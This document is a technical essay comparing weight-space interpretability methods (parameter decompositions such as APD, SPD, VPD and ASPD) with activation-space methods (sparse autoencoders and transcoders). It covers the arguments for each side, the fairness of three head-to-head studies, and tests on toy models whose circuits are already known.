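# Choosing between weight-space and activation-space interpretability: the tests that would decide, and which have been run

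## The two research programs and what a choice between them involves

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network's internal workings produce its behavior. Training, rather than a designer, sets the millions or billions of numbers in the network. Designers do choose units such as single neurons, but these rarely match single concepts or jobs, so researchers look for other ways to divide the network. Two research programs differ over what to divide. The activation-space program decomposes activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes anew for every input. The weight-space program decomposes weights, the fixed numbers that turn one activation vector into the next.

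The activation-space program is older and larger. It reached billion-parameter models in mid-2024, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The method that began the current line of weight-space work appeared only in January 2025, and researchers applied its successors to a small language model in 2026.

### One layer, two things to take apart

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on each position separately, and they are the simplest place to see how the programs differ. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP computes

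h = φ(W_in x)

y = W_out h

The vector x comes from the residual stream. The matrix W_in turns it into a longer vector, the nonlinear function φ acts on each entry, and W_out turns the result into y, which the layer adds back to the residual stream. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues trained for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), x and y have 768 entries and the longer vector has 3,072, so each matrix holds about 2.4 million weights.

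An activation-space method collects many x, h or y vectors while the network processes text, then looks for recurring components in them. A weight-space method divides the matrices W_in and W_out into parts. It also needs text, because only inputs can show which parts of a matrix matter when. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account from the company behind the 2026 work, gives the reason for studying weights: activations are the inputs and outputs of computations, and someone who can read both still lacks an explanation of the step between them.

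### Activation dictionaries and their losses

Single neurons often respond in several unrelated contexts, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. If only a few features are active on any one token, an algorithm might recover the directions from the activations alone.

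The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard attempt. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of values, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes the two steps as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

where σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Each entry of the list is a latent. It has a direction, the matching column of W_dec, and an activation on each token, the matching value in f(x). Training minimizes the average of

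‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

which is the form in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025). The squared error rewards accurate rebuilding, while the other term adds up the latent activations and so makes a crowded description expensive. The constant λ sets the exchange rate. Many newer SAEs drop this penalty and fix the number of active latents directly: a TopK SAE keeps the k largest on each token, and a BatchTopK SAE keeps a fixed average across a batch. That average number of active parts per token is the L0, and it serves as the common measure of sparsity for both programs. A known side effect of enlarging a dictionary is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents take the place of one general latent.

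An SAE describes a vector without giving any account of how the layer made it. A transcoder comes closer. Its encoder reads the layer's input x, and its decoder has to predict the layer's output y. For a per-layer transcoder (PLT) the loss is

‖y − ŷ(x)‖² + a sparsity term, with ŷ(x) = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

so a trained PLT can stand in for the MLP that it imitates. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a latent that reads the residual stream at layer k has one decoder vector for layer k and another for every later layer. The prediction for layer l therefore collects contributions from all latents at or before it:

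ŷ_l = Σ W_dec(k→l) f_k(x_k), summed over all layers k ≤ l

The CLT loss sums the squared errors ‖y_l − ŷ_l‖² over all layers and again includes a sparsity term. A CLT can give a considerably shorter description than a set of PLTs, because when several consecutive layers write the same information, one CLT latent can account for all of it, while the PLTs would need one latent per layer.

Transcoders are replacement models that substitute a wide, sparse layer for one of the network's own. Bushnaq and colleagues object that such a layer can carry out computations that the original architecture could not represent, so a close match in outputs does not show that the internal computations match. The border between the two programs is not settled, though. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) count the transcoder as a special case of parameter decomposition.

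### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of pieces. The current method of the Goodfire group is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), in which

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each term U_c V_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. Given an input x, the subcomponent computes the inner product V_cᵀx, which measures how much of the direction V_c is present in x, and adds that multiple of U_c to the output. In the field's shorthand, it reads one direction and writes another. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues found subcomponents of one W_out matrix that were active on the opening characters of emoticons and hardly anywhere else. The remainder Δ is the difference between W and the sum of the subcomponents, so the decomposition is exact.

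Singular value decomposition also splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, but it never gives more pieces than the matrix's rank, and its pieces don't depend on what later layers do with the output. VPD allows more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which superposition requires, and selects them by their effect on the network's final output. The selection rule matters most, because any matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind and almost all of them are meaningless.

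To decide which subcomponents matter on a given input, VPD trains a second neural network alongside the decomposition. This causal importance function takes in the target model's hidden activations and gives each subcomponent, at each token position, a value g between 0 and 1. A value of 1 is a prediction that removing the subcomponent would change the model's output. A value of 0 is a prediction that one could remove it, wholly or partly, without effect. Training checks the predictions by ablation, which means removing or shrinking parts and measuring what changes. Each subcomponent gets a mask m somewhere between its g and 1, and the model runs with the altered matrix

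W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ

A subcomponent with g = 1 is kept at full size, one with g = 0.3 may be scaled down to as little as 30 percent, and one with g = 0 may be removed entirely. The remainder Δ has importance zero by definition, so the network should work without it. The loss is the KL divergence (the usual measure of distance between two probability distributions) between the model's next-token predictions before and after these changes.

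Checking every allowed combination of masks would take far too many runs. VPD draws some combinations at random and finds others by adversarial ablation, a gradient search for the combination of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal does most damage. The complete loss has five terms:

L_VPD = β₁ L_adversarial-recon + β₂ L_stochastic-recon + β₃ L_importance-minimality + β₄ L_frequency-minimality + β₅ L_Delta-L2

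They serve four aims.

| Aim | What it requires | What enforces it in VPD |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter-faithful | The components sum to the network's weights | The remainder Δ, and a penalty on its size (Delta-L2) |
| Minimal | As few components as possible matter on any one input | A penalty on causal importance, summed over subcomponents and averaged over tokens (importance minimality) |
| Mechanistically faithful | Every subset that includes the causally important components is enough to compute the output | Output divergence under random and under adversarial masks |
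| Simple | Each component contains as little computational machinery as possible | The rank-one form, and a penalty on frequent use (frequency minimality) |

Mechanistic faithfulness is the aim most widely used outside VPD. In general, it means how well an explanation describes the computation the network performs, not only its output.

The frequency penalty discourages merging unrelated mechanisms into one subcomponent. Two mechanisms that never operate on the same token can sometimes sum to a rank-one matrix, and the importance-minimality penalty doesn't favor separating them. That penalty is 1,000 for a merged subcomponent that is fully important on 1,000 tokens, and it is also 1,000 in total for two separate subcomponents that are each fully important on 500. The frequency penalty is roughly N log₂(1 + N) for a subcomponent used on N tokens. It comes to about 9,970 for the merged subcomponent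 and 8,970 for the separate pair, so training favors the split.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to the 24 weight matrices in their 67-million-parameter model other than those that turn tokens into vectors and back. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and on average 205 were causally important at each token position. A mechanism that spans several matrices would have to be represented by a group of subcomponents. The researchers provide a clustering procedure for this but seldom use it. They also concede that rank and frequency are proxies for simplicity, since they have no principled measure of how simple a computation is.

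### From APD to SPD to VPD

The lineage starts with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Each APD component held a value for every weight in the network, so a hundred components took a hundred times the model's memory. APD used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered, then trained the sum of the k highest scorers to reproduce the network's output. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, but only within a narrow range of settings, and the user had to guess k beforehand. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the components to rank-one subcomponents and replaced the gradient estimates and fixed k with a learned causal importance function and random masks. Their method, SPD, gave each subcomponent a tiny importance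 network whose only input was that subcomponent's response at one token. This suits toy models better than text, where importance can depend on context. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", in which such a network has to assign both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, although the later one probably matters more for what comes after "manager". VPD uses a transformer for the importance function, so it can take context into account. Its other main additions to SPD are the adversarial masks and the frequency penalty.

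### The argument that activation dictionaries describe the data

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) is the best-known argument against the activation-space program and appeared in the same month as APD. Chughtai and Bushnaq wrote it at Apollo Research, which was then developing APD, so the argument comes from the weight-space side. They distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations are whatever gives the shortest description of the vectors at a layer. Features of the model are the ones the network's own computations use, so that the causal graph of the whole network is as simple as possible when drawn in terms of them. The paper gives four premises, each with a toy example, meant to show that the two kinds of features differ.

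1. Activations carry structure from the data that the network never uses. Suppose a model computes some function of two inputs and treats them as independent, while in the data every pair of inputs happens to lie on a complicated curve. The curve will show up in the activations, and a dictionary will describe it, though nothing in the model depends on it. Real data contain far more regularities than a finite model could exploit.

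2. A dictionary can cut a space at different places from the later layers. An SAE might cover a curved region with 500 latents, each for one short segment, while the layers downstream work with 100 directions, coarse along most of the curve and fine at a few crucial stretches. The activations alone do not reveal where those stretches are.

3. Sparsity can favor compounds over their ingredients. Take a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and whose later layers read color and shape separately. Four latents, one per combination, describe every object with one active latent. Separate latents for color and shape need two. An SAE will therefore learn "red square", whatever the later layers do.

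4. Computation leaves by-products. Ten neurons can jointly approximate x², and the next matrix then reads a single direction in their ten-dimensional space. The other nine dimensions still vary from input to input, and a dictionary trained on the neurons has no means of telling the useful direction from the rest. When many such circuits overlap in one layer, the by-products may even look interpretable, because they cluster around the circuits that made them.

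Chughtai and Bushnaq conclude that a good decomposition needs information about how the network uses its activations, and that this information must be available before the features are chosen. They consider three sources for it: better guesses about the form of the computation, activations or gradients from several layers, and the weights, which contain the network's entire functional structure. Their argument is therefore a reason to pursue weight-space work, but it leaves the other two options open.

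There was already evidence from real networks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across initializations. If SAEs recovered one true dictionary, the runs should agree much more. The result does not show which features, if any, belong to the data alone. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), whose title states its finding, bears more directly on the point about unused structure. A randomly initialized network has learned nothing, so the coherence of any latents in it must come from the text and the architecture. But this is evidence against the metrics at least as much as against the dictionaries, since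 latents from a trained network may differ in ways the metrics do not detect.

### Replies to the argument

Most of the replies that matter are in the discussion under the post. One is that experiments can expose a feature the model ignores, by changing the feature during a run and checking whether the output changes as it should. The objection was that nobody knows exactly how the output should change, and that a direction merely close to the model's own would pass the same check. That seems right, but interventions can still rule out features with no effect, which answers the premise about structure in the data that the model doesn't use. They are much weaker at distinguishing a good approximation from the model's own direction.

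Another commenter doubted that mismatched dictionaries and compound features are much of a problem. The commenter argued that if the dictionary has "red square" and "red circle" and the model has "red", the combined effects of the two latents on later layers still give the effect of "red", and a person has learned which concepts are present. The authors answered that the same argument would justify using raw neurons. Neurons represent the activations without any error, and every feature of the model is some combination of them, yet nobody accepts a list of neurons as an explanation. The commenter replied that a person learns nothing from neurons about which concepts the model represents, but would learn a good deal from an imperfect dictionary. The disagreement is about goals. Compound features are acceptable to someone who wants to monitor a model for certain concepts, but not to someone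 who wants to reconstruct its algorithm.

Compound features are also less inevitable than the example with colors and shapes suggests. The authors themselves pointed out that when several features are active in each of two families, a dictionary of pairs needs more active latents than a dictionary of single features (nine rather than six if each family has three active features), so a well-tuned SAE will learn the single features. They still held that the sparsest description need not be the one the network uses.

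Several readers proposed repairs within the activation-space program, such as transcoders, or SAEs trained on the network's final output instead of on a layer's own vectors (end-to-end SAEs). The post's definition of "activation space interpretability" excludes these methods because it covers only work that explains a layer's inputs and outputs in isolation. In this debate, the term has since widened to include transcoders. Although the 2025 argument used the narrower definition, it applies in part to them too. One commenter described an MLP that only rotates a plane in which the data happen to form a curve. A transcoder trained on that layer would still break the curve into segments. The authors agreed that ordinary transcoders have problems similar to those of SAEs.

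A last objection applies to weight-space interpretability, because weights alone do not show what a model's computations are about. Even if we understand perfectly how a classifier separates A from B, its safety still depends on what A and B are. VPD also needs data, since its causal importance function learns from a text sample and people label its subcomponents by reading the passages on which they matter. Its protection against the four problems comes from the ablation requirement, and how well that requirement holds in practice is an empirical question. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed in the comments that their own argument is not conclusive, which is why the title includes "may be".

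### Three decisions that need different evidence

People who compare the two programs may be choosing a tool to use, a method to develop, or a program to fund. A result that settles one of these choices can be almost useless for another.

Someone choosing a tool has a particular model and a particular job, such as finding out whether a chatbot has a hidden objective. They need evidence that the tool does that job on models of about that size, within budget, and how it compares with simpler alternatives. Whether the parts it finds are the model's own matters only if it affects the job. The choice can also depend simply on which methods are available for the model. VPD has a published decomposition of one four-layer language model. Activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), a hybrid method from Cao and colleagues, learns activation features and weight components together and has been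 applied to an 8-billion-parameter model, though one matrix at a time.

For a researcher choosing a method to develop, the causes of a method's current score matter more than the score itself. The informative experiments vary the method while holding the model, the training objective and the sparsity fixed, or remove one term of a loss at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues list weaknesses of VPD that look fixable with ordinary engineering: a primitive adversarial search, a plain architecture for the causal importance function, and a clustering step that was not carefully tuned. For activation-space methods, the question is whether better training can fix feature splitting or whether the splitting follows from the sparsity objective, as the premise about compounds implies.

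Before funding a program for several years, a funder needs to know whether each generation of a method reaches larger models, and whether the remaining obstacles come from immaturity or from the choice of what to decompose. The funder's goal also matters. Barez and colleagues distinguish six research orientations, including pragmatic interpretability, which uses proxy tasks to work toward safety interventions, and ambitious interpretability, which seeks complete mechanistic understanding. A pragmatic funder has little reason to pay for mechanistic faithfulness unless it improves results on the tasks, while for an ambitious funder it is nearly the whole goal. A funder can also split money between the programs more easily than one researcher can split working hours.

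Five kinds of test can supply evidence for these choices. Tests on known circuits apply a method to a network whose mechanism researchers already understand and check whether the method recovers it. Tests of faithfulness run the network on only the selected parts, or ablate the supposedly unneeded ones, and measure how much the output changes. Tests of interpretability and stability check whether a part has a recognizable role and whether the same parts reappear in a second training run or a larger decomposition. Researchers often test for a recognizable role by intruder detection, in which a judge must pick out the one text example that does not belong to the part. In editing tests, researchers alter a part and measure whether the intended behavior changes while other behavior stays the same. In audits, they plant a hidden behavior in a model and measure whether investigators find it with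 the method's help. Tests on known circuits and tests of faithfulness give the most direct evidence about the premises behind a long-term bet, while audits give the most direct evidence for choosing a tool. Compute matters to all three decisions, because a method that passes every test on a four-layer model may still need too much of it to run on the models people worry about.

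## Making the comparison fair, and the head-to-head studies so far

Three teams have run methods from both programs on the same networks, and each team found that the method it had invented did well. VPD did well on its inventors' small model but poorly when the other two teams tested it. Model size may explain some of the disagreement, but the teams also differed in what they held equal between methods and in how they scored the results.

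### The three studies

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on their own four-layer model. They trained transcoders with dictionaries of roughly 4,000 and 32,000 latents, keeping between 8 and 64 latents active. To measure reconstruction, they replaced all four MLPs at once with each method's sparse version and recorded how much the model's next-token loss rose. They also ran intruder detection, enlarged each method's dictionary to see whether the number of parts in use also grew, and repeated the training with five random seeds. Unlike the transcoders, VPD also had to decompose the attention matrices.

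Cao and colleagues at the University of Florida designed ASPD to address two weaknesses they see in VPD. First, VPD does not use features in the activations to narrow down the possible decompositions of a matrix. Second, its training signal comes from the network's final output, which in a deep model may be dozens of layers away from the matrix. For a matrix W that turns x into y = Wx, ASPD works as follows.

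1. An encoder like that of an SAE reads a residual-stream vector r close to the matrix and keeps about 32 latents active per token.
2. Every latent c has a partner, the rank-one weight component u_c v_cᵀ. The component is on (gate g_c = 1) when its latent is active and off (g_c = 0) otherwise.
3. The components that are on have to rebuild the matrix's output: ŷ = Σ g_c (v_cᵀx) u_c.
4. A decoder has to rebuild r from the same latents, giving r̂.

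The loss is ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖r − r̂‖², and both errors can be measured at the matrix. Ideally, Cao and colleagues would have measured how much removing each component changes each activation feature, or the reverse, and trained for few strong links. With 24,576 of each, as in their GPT-2 experiment, that would mean measuring about 604 million pairs at every training step. The shared index is a substitute that takes less compute. It guarantees that a component and its latent are active on the same tokens, but not that u_c or v_c points in the latent's direction.

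The study compares ASPD, VPD, a version of VPD with the local error ‖y − ŷ‖² added to its loss, and a transcoder refitted to a single matrix (PD Transcoder). Each method decomposed one matrix in each of three models: the first MLP matrix in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the second MLP matrix in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, and the attention output matrix in layer 17 of Qwen-3-8B. Every method received 2 billion tokens, a target L0 of 32 and the same number of components. The study scored how interpretable the components were, how much they overlapped, whether a component's effect matched its apparent meaning, and how precisely deleting components could edit the model.

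Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a third direct comparison in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, although much of it uses a modified VPD. Their method, sparse weight decomposition (SWD), approximates a matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. This again gives a sum of rank-one pieces, but each piece connects to only some of the input and output entries, and all pieces are active on every token. They replaced one MLP matrix with SWD, a transcoder or VPD in GPT-2 small, three Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-27B. For tasks such as choosing the right pronoun, they then looked for the smallest set of parts that preserves the behavior when kept, or damages it when removed.

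The study compared these circuits only between replacements whose next-token loss, before pruning, differed by at most 0.001. The original VPD never reached the required quality, so the circuit comparison used a variant trained to rebuild the matrix's output instead of the model's predictions. The study therefore compares the original VPD with a transcoder only on the quality of the replacement.

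### What counts as one active part

An L0 of 16 can stand for very different amounts of machinery. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that no count treats the methods exactly alike, so they report three:

- active parts per module, where a module is one weight matrix for VPD and one encoder for a transcoder
- active parts per MLP reconstruction, which allows for VPD's two matrices per MLP and for CLT latents that write to several layers
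- total active parameters, which allows for the size of each part

These counts diverge widely in their model, where the residual stream is 768 wide and the MLP's hidden layer is 3,072 wide. A subcomponent of either MLP matrix has one vector of each width, so it has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 parameters. A PLT latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector of 768 entries each, or 1,536 parameters. With 16 active parts per module, a PLT uses 16 × 1,536 = 24,576 parameters in a layer. VPD has two MLP matrices per layer, so it uses 2 × 16 × 3,840 = 122,880, five times as many. A CLT latent's size depends on its layer. In the first layer it has one encoder vector and four decoder vectors, which makes it as large as a subcomponent, while in the last layer it is the size of a PLT latent.

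| Count, with 16 active parts per module | VPD | PLT | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parts per module | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Active parts per MLP reconstruction | 32 | 16 | 40 (average over four layers) |
| Active parameters per layer | 122,880 | 24,576 | 43,008 (average over four layers) |

VPD beat the standard transcoders on all three counts, so the choice of count did not produce that result. But all three leave out two things a VPD explanation relies on. The first is the causal importance function, which selects which components are active. It uses the activations entering all 24 matrices at every position in the text, including later positions, and none of the counts include its parameters. By contrast, whether a transcoder latent switches on depends on its own encoder vector and the current token's activations (under BatchTopK, it also has to rank high enough among the others).

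The second is interaction. The outputs of active transcoder latents add up, whereas subcomponents of W_in pass through the MLP's nonlinearity together, so the effect of one depends on which others are active. Yan and colleagues tested for this in their own rank-one units and found broader interactions among units before the nonlinearity than among those after it. Understanding 16 subcomponents of W_in one by one may therefore not be enough to know what they do together.

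The cutoff for "active" also matters. With VPD, one can count all subcomponents with causal importance above zero or only those above, say, 0.1, but a TopK transcoder has no comparable setting.

Yan and colleagues use a fourth count, active edges, meaning the nonzero entries in the read and write vectors of the selected parts. For transcoders and VPD, whose vectors are dense, this is the same as counting active parameters. SWD is designed to keep this count low. The GPT-2 matrix in their main comparison has about 2.36 million weights, and its SWD version has half as many nonzero entries, about 1.18 million. A dense part of that matrix has 3,840 entries, so about 307 transcoder latents use as many edges as the entire SWD version. The researchers also report the number of selected parts, where SWD has no such built-in advantage.

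### The training objective

A method tends to score well on what it was trained to do. VPD is trained to preserve the model's final predictions, so a test based on next-token loss is much closer to its training objective than to a standard transcoder's. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this is somewhat unfair, and they trained a second set of transcoders on VPD's own objective, the KL divergence at the model's output. VPD no longer had a clear lead over these transcoders.

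Running this control means choosing what input the transcoders in later layers receive. Under the clean-input protocol, each one receives the residual stream of the unmodified model. Under the error-propagating protocol, it receives whatever the earlier replacements have produced, including their errors. The single-layer protocol replaces only one MLP at a time. The researchers trained transcoders under each protocol and tested every one under all three. A transcoder trained with propagating errors can learn to correct the mistakes of earlier transcoders instead of imitating its own MLP, and testing it only under that protocol would not reveal this.

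The cross-testing is informative but not neutral, because VPD's training includes conditions resembling all of these protocols, while each transcoder was trained under only one. On each training step, VPD partly removes random subcomponents from a random subset of the matrices. A transcoder trained on a mixture of protocols would be a closer match, but the comparison doesn't include one.

In the study by Cao and colleagues, the mismatch is reversed. ASPD and PD Transcoder learn to reconstruct the matrix's output, and two of the four tests examine features of that output. The original VPD has no loss term on it. Adding one was the right control, but the resulting method is also trained on VPD's ablation losses, so its objective still differs from ASPD's.

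### Training tokens, tuning and dictionary size

Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences with 512 tokens each, or about 13.1 billion tokens. Each transcoder received 500 million, about 26 times fewer. This difference favors VPD unless the transcoders had stopped improving by then.

Cao and colleagues gave every method 2 billion tokens. This may put VPD at a disadvantage, because it is less than a sixth of what VPD's inventors used, and VPD's training signal is less direct than ASPD's. Yan and colleagues chose a third policy: they held the quality of the replacement fixed and let the amount of data vary. Under this policy, SWD needed less than 1 percent of the data that the other methods used. Equal data is better for finding out which method learns faster, and equal quality is better for comparing the parts themselves. Neither policy equalizes compute,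 because a VPD training step takes much more compute than a transcoder step.

Tuning effort is harder to measure. VPD's inventors say that a new model usually requires changes to six settings, three of which need extensive tuning: the weight of the importance penalty, the learning rate, and the learning rate of the adversarial search. They had already tuned these settings for their own model, and they used one learning rate for all their transcoders. Cao and colleagues copied VPD's published learning rate and used a single set of VPD loss weights for all three models, so it is unclear whether VPD performed as well as it could have. They noticed that the importance penalty was often too weak or too strong, and they wrote an automatic adjustment to keep L0 near its target. To stay faithful to the original method, they left this adjustment out of plain VPD in the main comparison. They tested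 it separately, and it did not fix VPD's problems on the larger models.

The transcoder baseline also differs between the two studies. Cao and colleagues added two refinements from SAE research to theirs. An auxiliary loss revives latents that have stopped firing, and a Matryoshka loss trains each of several progressively larger portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the target on its own. Bushnaq and colleagues describe theirs only as BatchTopK transcoders. Transcoders with these refinements might have done better against VPD on the four-layer model.

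Even giving each method the same number of parts can favor one side. The first MLP matrix of GPT-2 small has the same shape as W_in in the VPD model, 768 by 3,072. Bushnaq and colleagues gave W_in 3,072 subcomponents, and they advise staying within about a factor of two of the number in use. Cao and colleagues gave the GPT-2 matrix 24,576, eight times as many. A surplus that large is routine for SAEs and transcoders, but it goes against the advice for VPD unless the GPT-2 matrix contains far more mechanisms than W_in. Cao and colleagues also followed SAE practice in setting an L0 target of 32, whereas the 205 active subcomponents in VPD's own decomposition average between 8 and 9 per matrix.

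### The yardstick and who applies it

Cao and colleagues used the features of an SAE trained on the matrix's output to measure editing and how well a component's meaning matches its effect. They trained this SAE separately so that ASPD would not be graded on its own features. But the SAE still closely resembles ASPD's encoder, with the same BatchTopK rule, Matryoshka loss and L0. The two are most alike on Qwen-3-8B, where ASPD's encoder reads the residual stream after the attention layer has written to it, so its input already contains the output that the SAE describes.

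SAE-based tests have a deeper problem if Chughtai and Bushnaq are right that SAEs pick up structure the model never uses. VPD's training preserves only the final predictions, so a subcomponent can disturb features that later layers ignore. An SAE-based test counts each such disturbance as a side effect of an edit, even though it doesn't change the model's behavior. The side effect matters to someone who plans to monitor the model with SAEs, but it may be an artifact of the test for someone who wants to find mechanisms.

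Next-token loss has the opposite weakness. It is an average over ordinary text, so a replacement can score well while getting a rare mechanism wrong. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that, under their own matching rule, two replacements with almost the same loss may still differ from the original model on particular inputs. They also score each circuit against its own unpruned replacement, so a small circuit can reproduce its replacement's behavior very well even where the replacement differs from the original model.

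A method's inventors also choose where to test it. Bushnaq and colleagues used a four-layer model that VPD can decompose in full, while the other two teams mostly worked on single matrices, where VPD loses whatever it gains from handling all the matrices together. Even in good faith, people tend to test their own method where they expect it to work, and they know best how to fix its failures. Results that count against the team reporting them therefore deserve extra weight. Two such results are that VPD loses its lead under matched objectives and that PD Transcoder equals or beats ASPD on several measures. A better test would have each method's developers tune it on the same model within the same compute budget, with someone outside both teams choosing the metrics.

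### Whether a transcoder is a parameter decomposition

Cao and colleagues argue that a transcoder is itself a parameter decomposition method. If so, much of the contest between the programs would be a dispute about names. They derive the transcoder from ASPD in three steps: drop the requirement to rebuild r, let the encoder read the matrix's own input x, and use each encoder vector as the component's read direction v_c as well. Without constant terms, the prediction becomes

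ŷ = Σ 1[v_cᵀx > 0] (v_cᵀx) u_c = Σ ReLU(v_cᵀx) u_c

where 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the formula for a transcoder, and each latent corresponds to a rank-one matrix u_c v_cᵀ that switches on and off. The algebra is correct. It shows that a transcoder is made of pieces with the form of weights, but not that they are pieces of the model's weights.

The difference shows up in a layer with one number as input, one number as output, and weight W = 1, so that y = x. A transcoder can reproduce this layer perfectly with two latents. The first reads x and writes what it reads, and the second reads −x and writes −1 times what it reads. When x = 3, only the first is active, and it outputs 3. When x = −2, only the second is active, and it outputs −2. Multiplying each latent's read weight by its write weight gives 1 × 1 = 1 and (−1) × (−1) = 1. These sum to 2, although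 the layer's weight is 1.

VPD's training would penalize this solution. At x = 3 the second piece is supposedly unneeded, so the output should stay at 3 whether that piece is absent, half present or fully present. But when it is fully present, the output rises to 6. The solution that satisfies VPD is one piece of size 1 that is always active.

ASPD can end up with the same faulty pair, because its loss depends on W only through the matrix's outputs and doesn't require the components to add up to W. One could train ASPD from recorded x, y and r without access to the weights, so its training is an activation-space procedure even though its results have the form of weights. The lack of a sum constraint can matter for editing, since Cao and colleagues edit a model by subtracting components from W. In the example, subtracting the first component leaves a weight of 0, so the layer also outputs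 0 for negative inputs, which that component never handled. Subtracting both leaves −1, so the layer reverses the sign of every input. The size of such errors in a real matrix has to be measured.

The argument also doesn't carry over to transcoders as people normally use them. A normal transcoder replaces a whole MLP, which contains two matrices and a nonlinearity, so there is no single W for its pieces to add up to. When PD Transcoder is fitted to the second matrix of an MLP, it reads the vector inside the MLP, whereas a normal transcoder reads the residual stream. Cao and colleagues suspect that this narrower input explains PD Transcoder's weak interpretability score on Gemma-2-2B. If they are right, that score is weak evidence about normal transcoders.

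Still, it is easy to make a decomposition add up to the weights. Yan and colleagues built an exact decomposition of a GPT-2 matrix from randomly chosen directions, as a control for their own method, and VPD's remainder Δ makes its sum exact whatever the subcomponents are. It is harder to ensure that the unneeded parts, including the remainder, can be removed in any combination.

| Method | What the parts must rebuild | What switches a part on | Parts sum to the weights | Trained so that unneeded parts are removable in any combination |
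|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | The model's final predictions | A separate transformer | Yes, with the remainder | Yes |
| ASPD | The matrix's output, and a nearby residual-stream vector | An SAE-type encoder | Not required | No |
| PD Transcoder | The matrix's output | The part's own read direction | Not required | No |
| Normal transcoder | The MLP's output | The part's own read direction | No single matrix to sum to | No |
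| SWD | The matrix's output | Nothing: every part is always on | Approximately | No |

Cao and colleagues tested whether ASPD should have VPD's two requirements. Adding either one to PD Transcoder lowered most of its scores, and removing either from their modified VPD had mixed effects, so they left both out of ASPD. The test was incomplete because they could adapt only the random masks to PD Transcoder, not the adversarial ones. They also say the ablation requirement may still be valuable because it encourages components that can be edited independently and prevents feature splitting by design.

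The remaining distinction is therefore mostly the ablation requirement, and of these methods only VPD trains for it. ASPD's results on an 8-billion-parameter model are evidence that a local training signal and a link to activation features work at that size, but not that a decomposition meeting VPD's standard of mechanistic faithfulness can be found there.

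## Testing on circuits that are already known

A circuit is the set of parts in a network, and the connections between them, that together produce one behavior. Testing on known circuits can help decide between weight-space and activation-space methods, because two methods can reproduce a model's output equally well while only one finds how the model produces it.

A careful version has four steps.

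1. Write down the expected mechanism before running anything: which matrices it uses, at which tokens, and how many parts it should have.
2. Train the decomposition without any labels from the circuit.
3. Match the learned parts to the expected parts by a rule fixed in advance.
4. Count the expected parts that have no match and also the learned parts that match nothing.

The rule for matching learned parts to the true mechanism depends on the network. If the mechanism is a list of vectors, researchers can find the learned part closest in direction to each true vector, then record the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths. The ratio reveals shrinkage, in which a method finds the right direction but makes the part too small. No such list is available for language models, so researchers have to compare verbal descriptions of the parts or observe how the model behaves when parts are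 kept or removed.

The value of a test result depends on how certain it is that the known circuit is correct. That certainty is highest in toy models, where the task determines the mechanism, and lowest in language models, where the "known" circuit is itself a research finding.

### Toy models

The simplest case is the toy model of superposition, which Braun and colleagues used to test APD. It squeezes a long input x through a short hidden vector and tries to restore it:

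x̂ = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

Only a few entries of x are nonzero at a time. Suppose x has five entries and the hidden vector has two. Then W has five columns, w₁ to w₅, and entry i of x adds x_i w_i to the hidden vector. There are five expected mechanisms, each a copy of W with all but one column set to zero.

Braun and colleagues added two toy models of their own. One performs what they call compressed computation, which means it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. The other extends this model over several layers, so that a single mechanism includes weights from more than one layer. They report that APD recovered the expected mechanisms in all three models, up to a small error. Bushnaq and colleagues then ran SPD on the same three models and on two harder ones: a superposition model with an extra identity matrix acting on the hidden vector,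 and a deeper version of the cross-layer model. SPD recovered the mechanisms in all five and avoided APD's shrinkage. Bushnaq and colleagues had great difficulty getting APD to decompose the two new models correctly.

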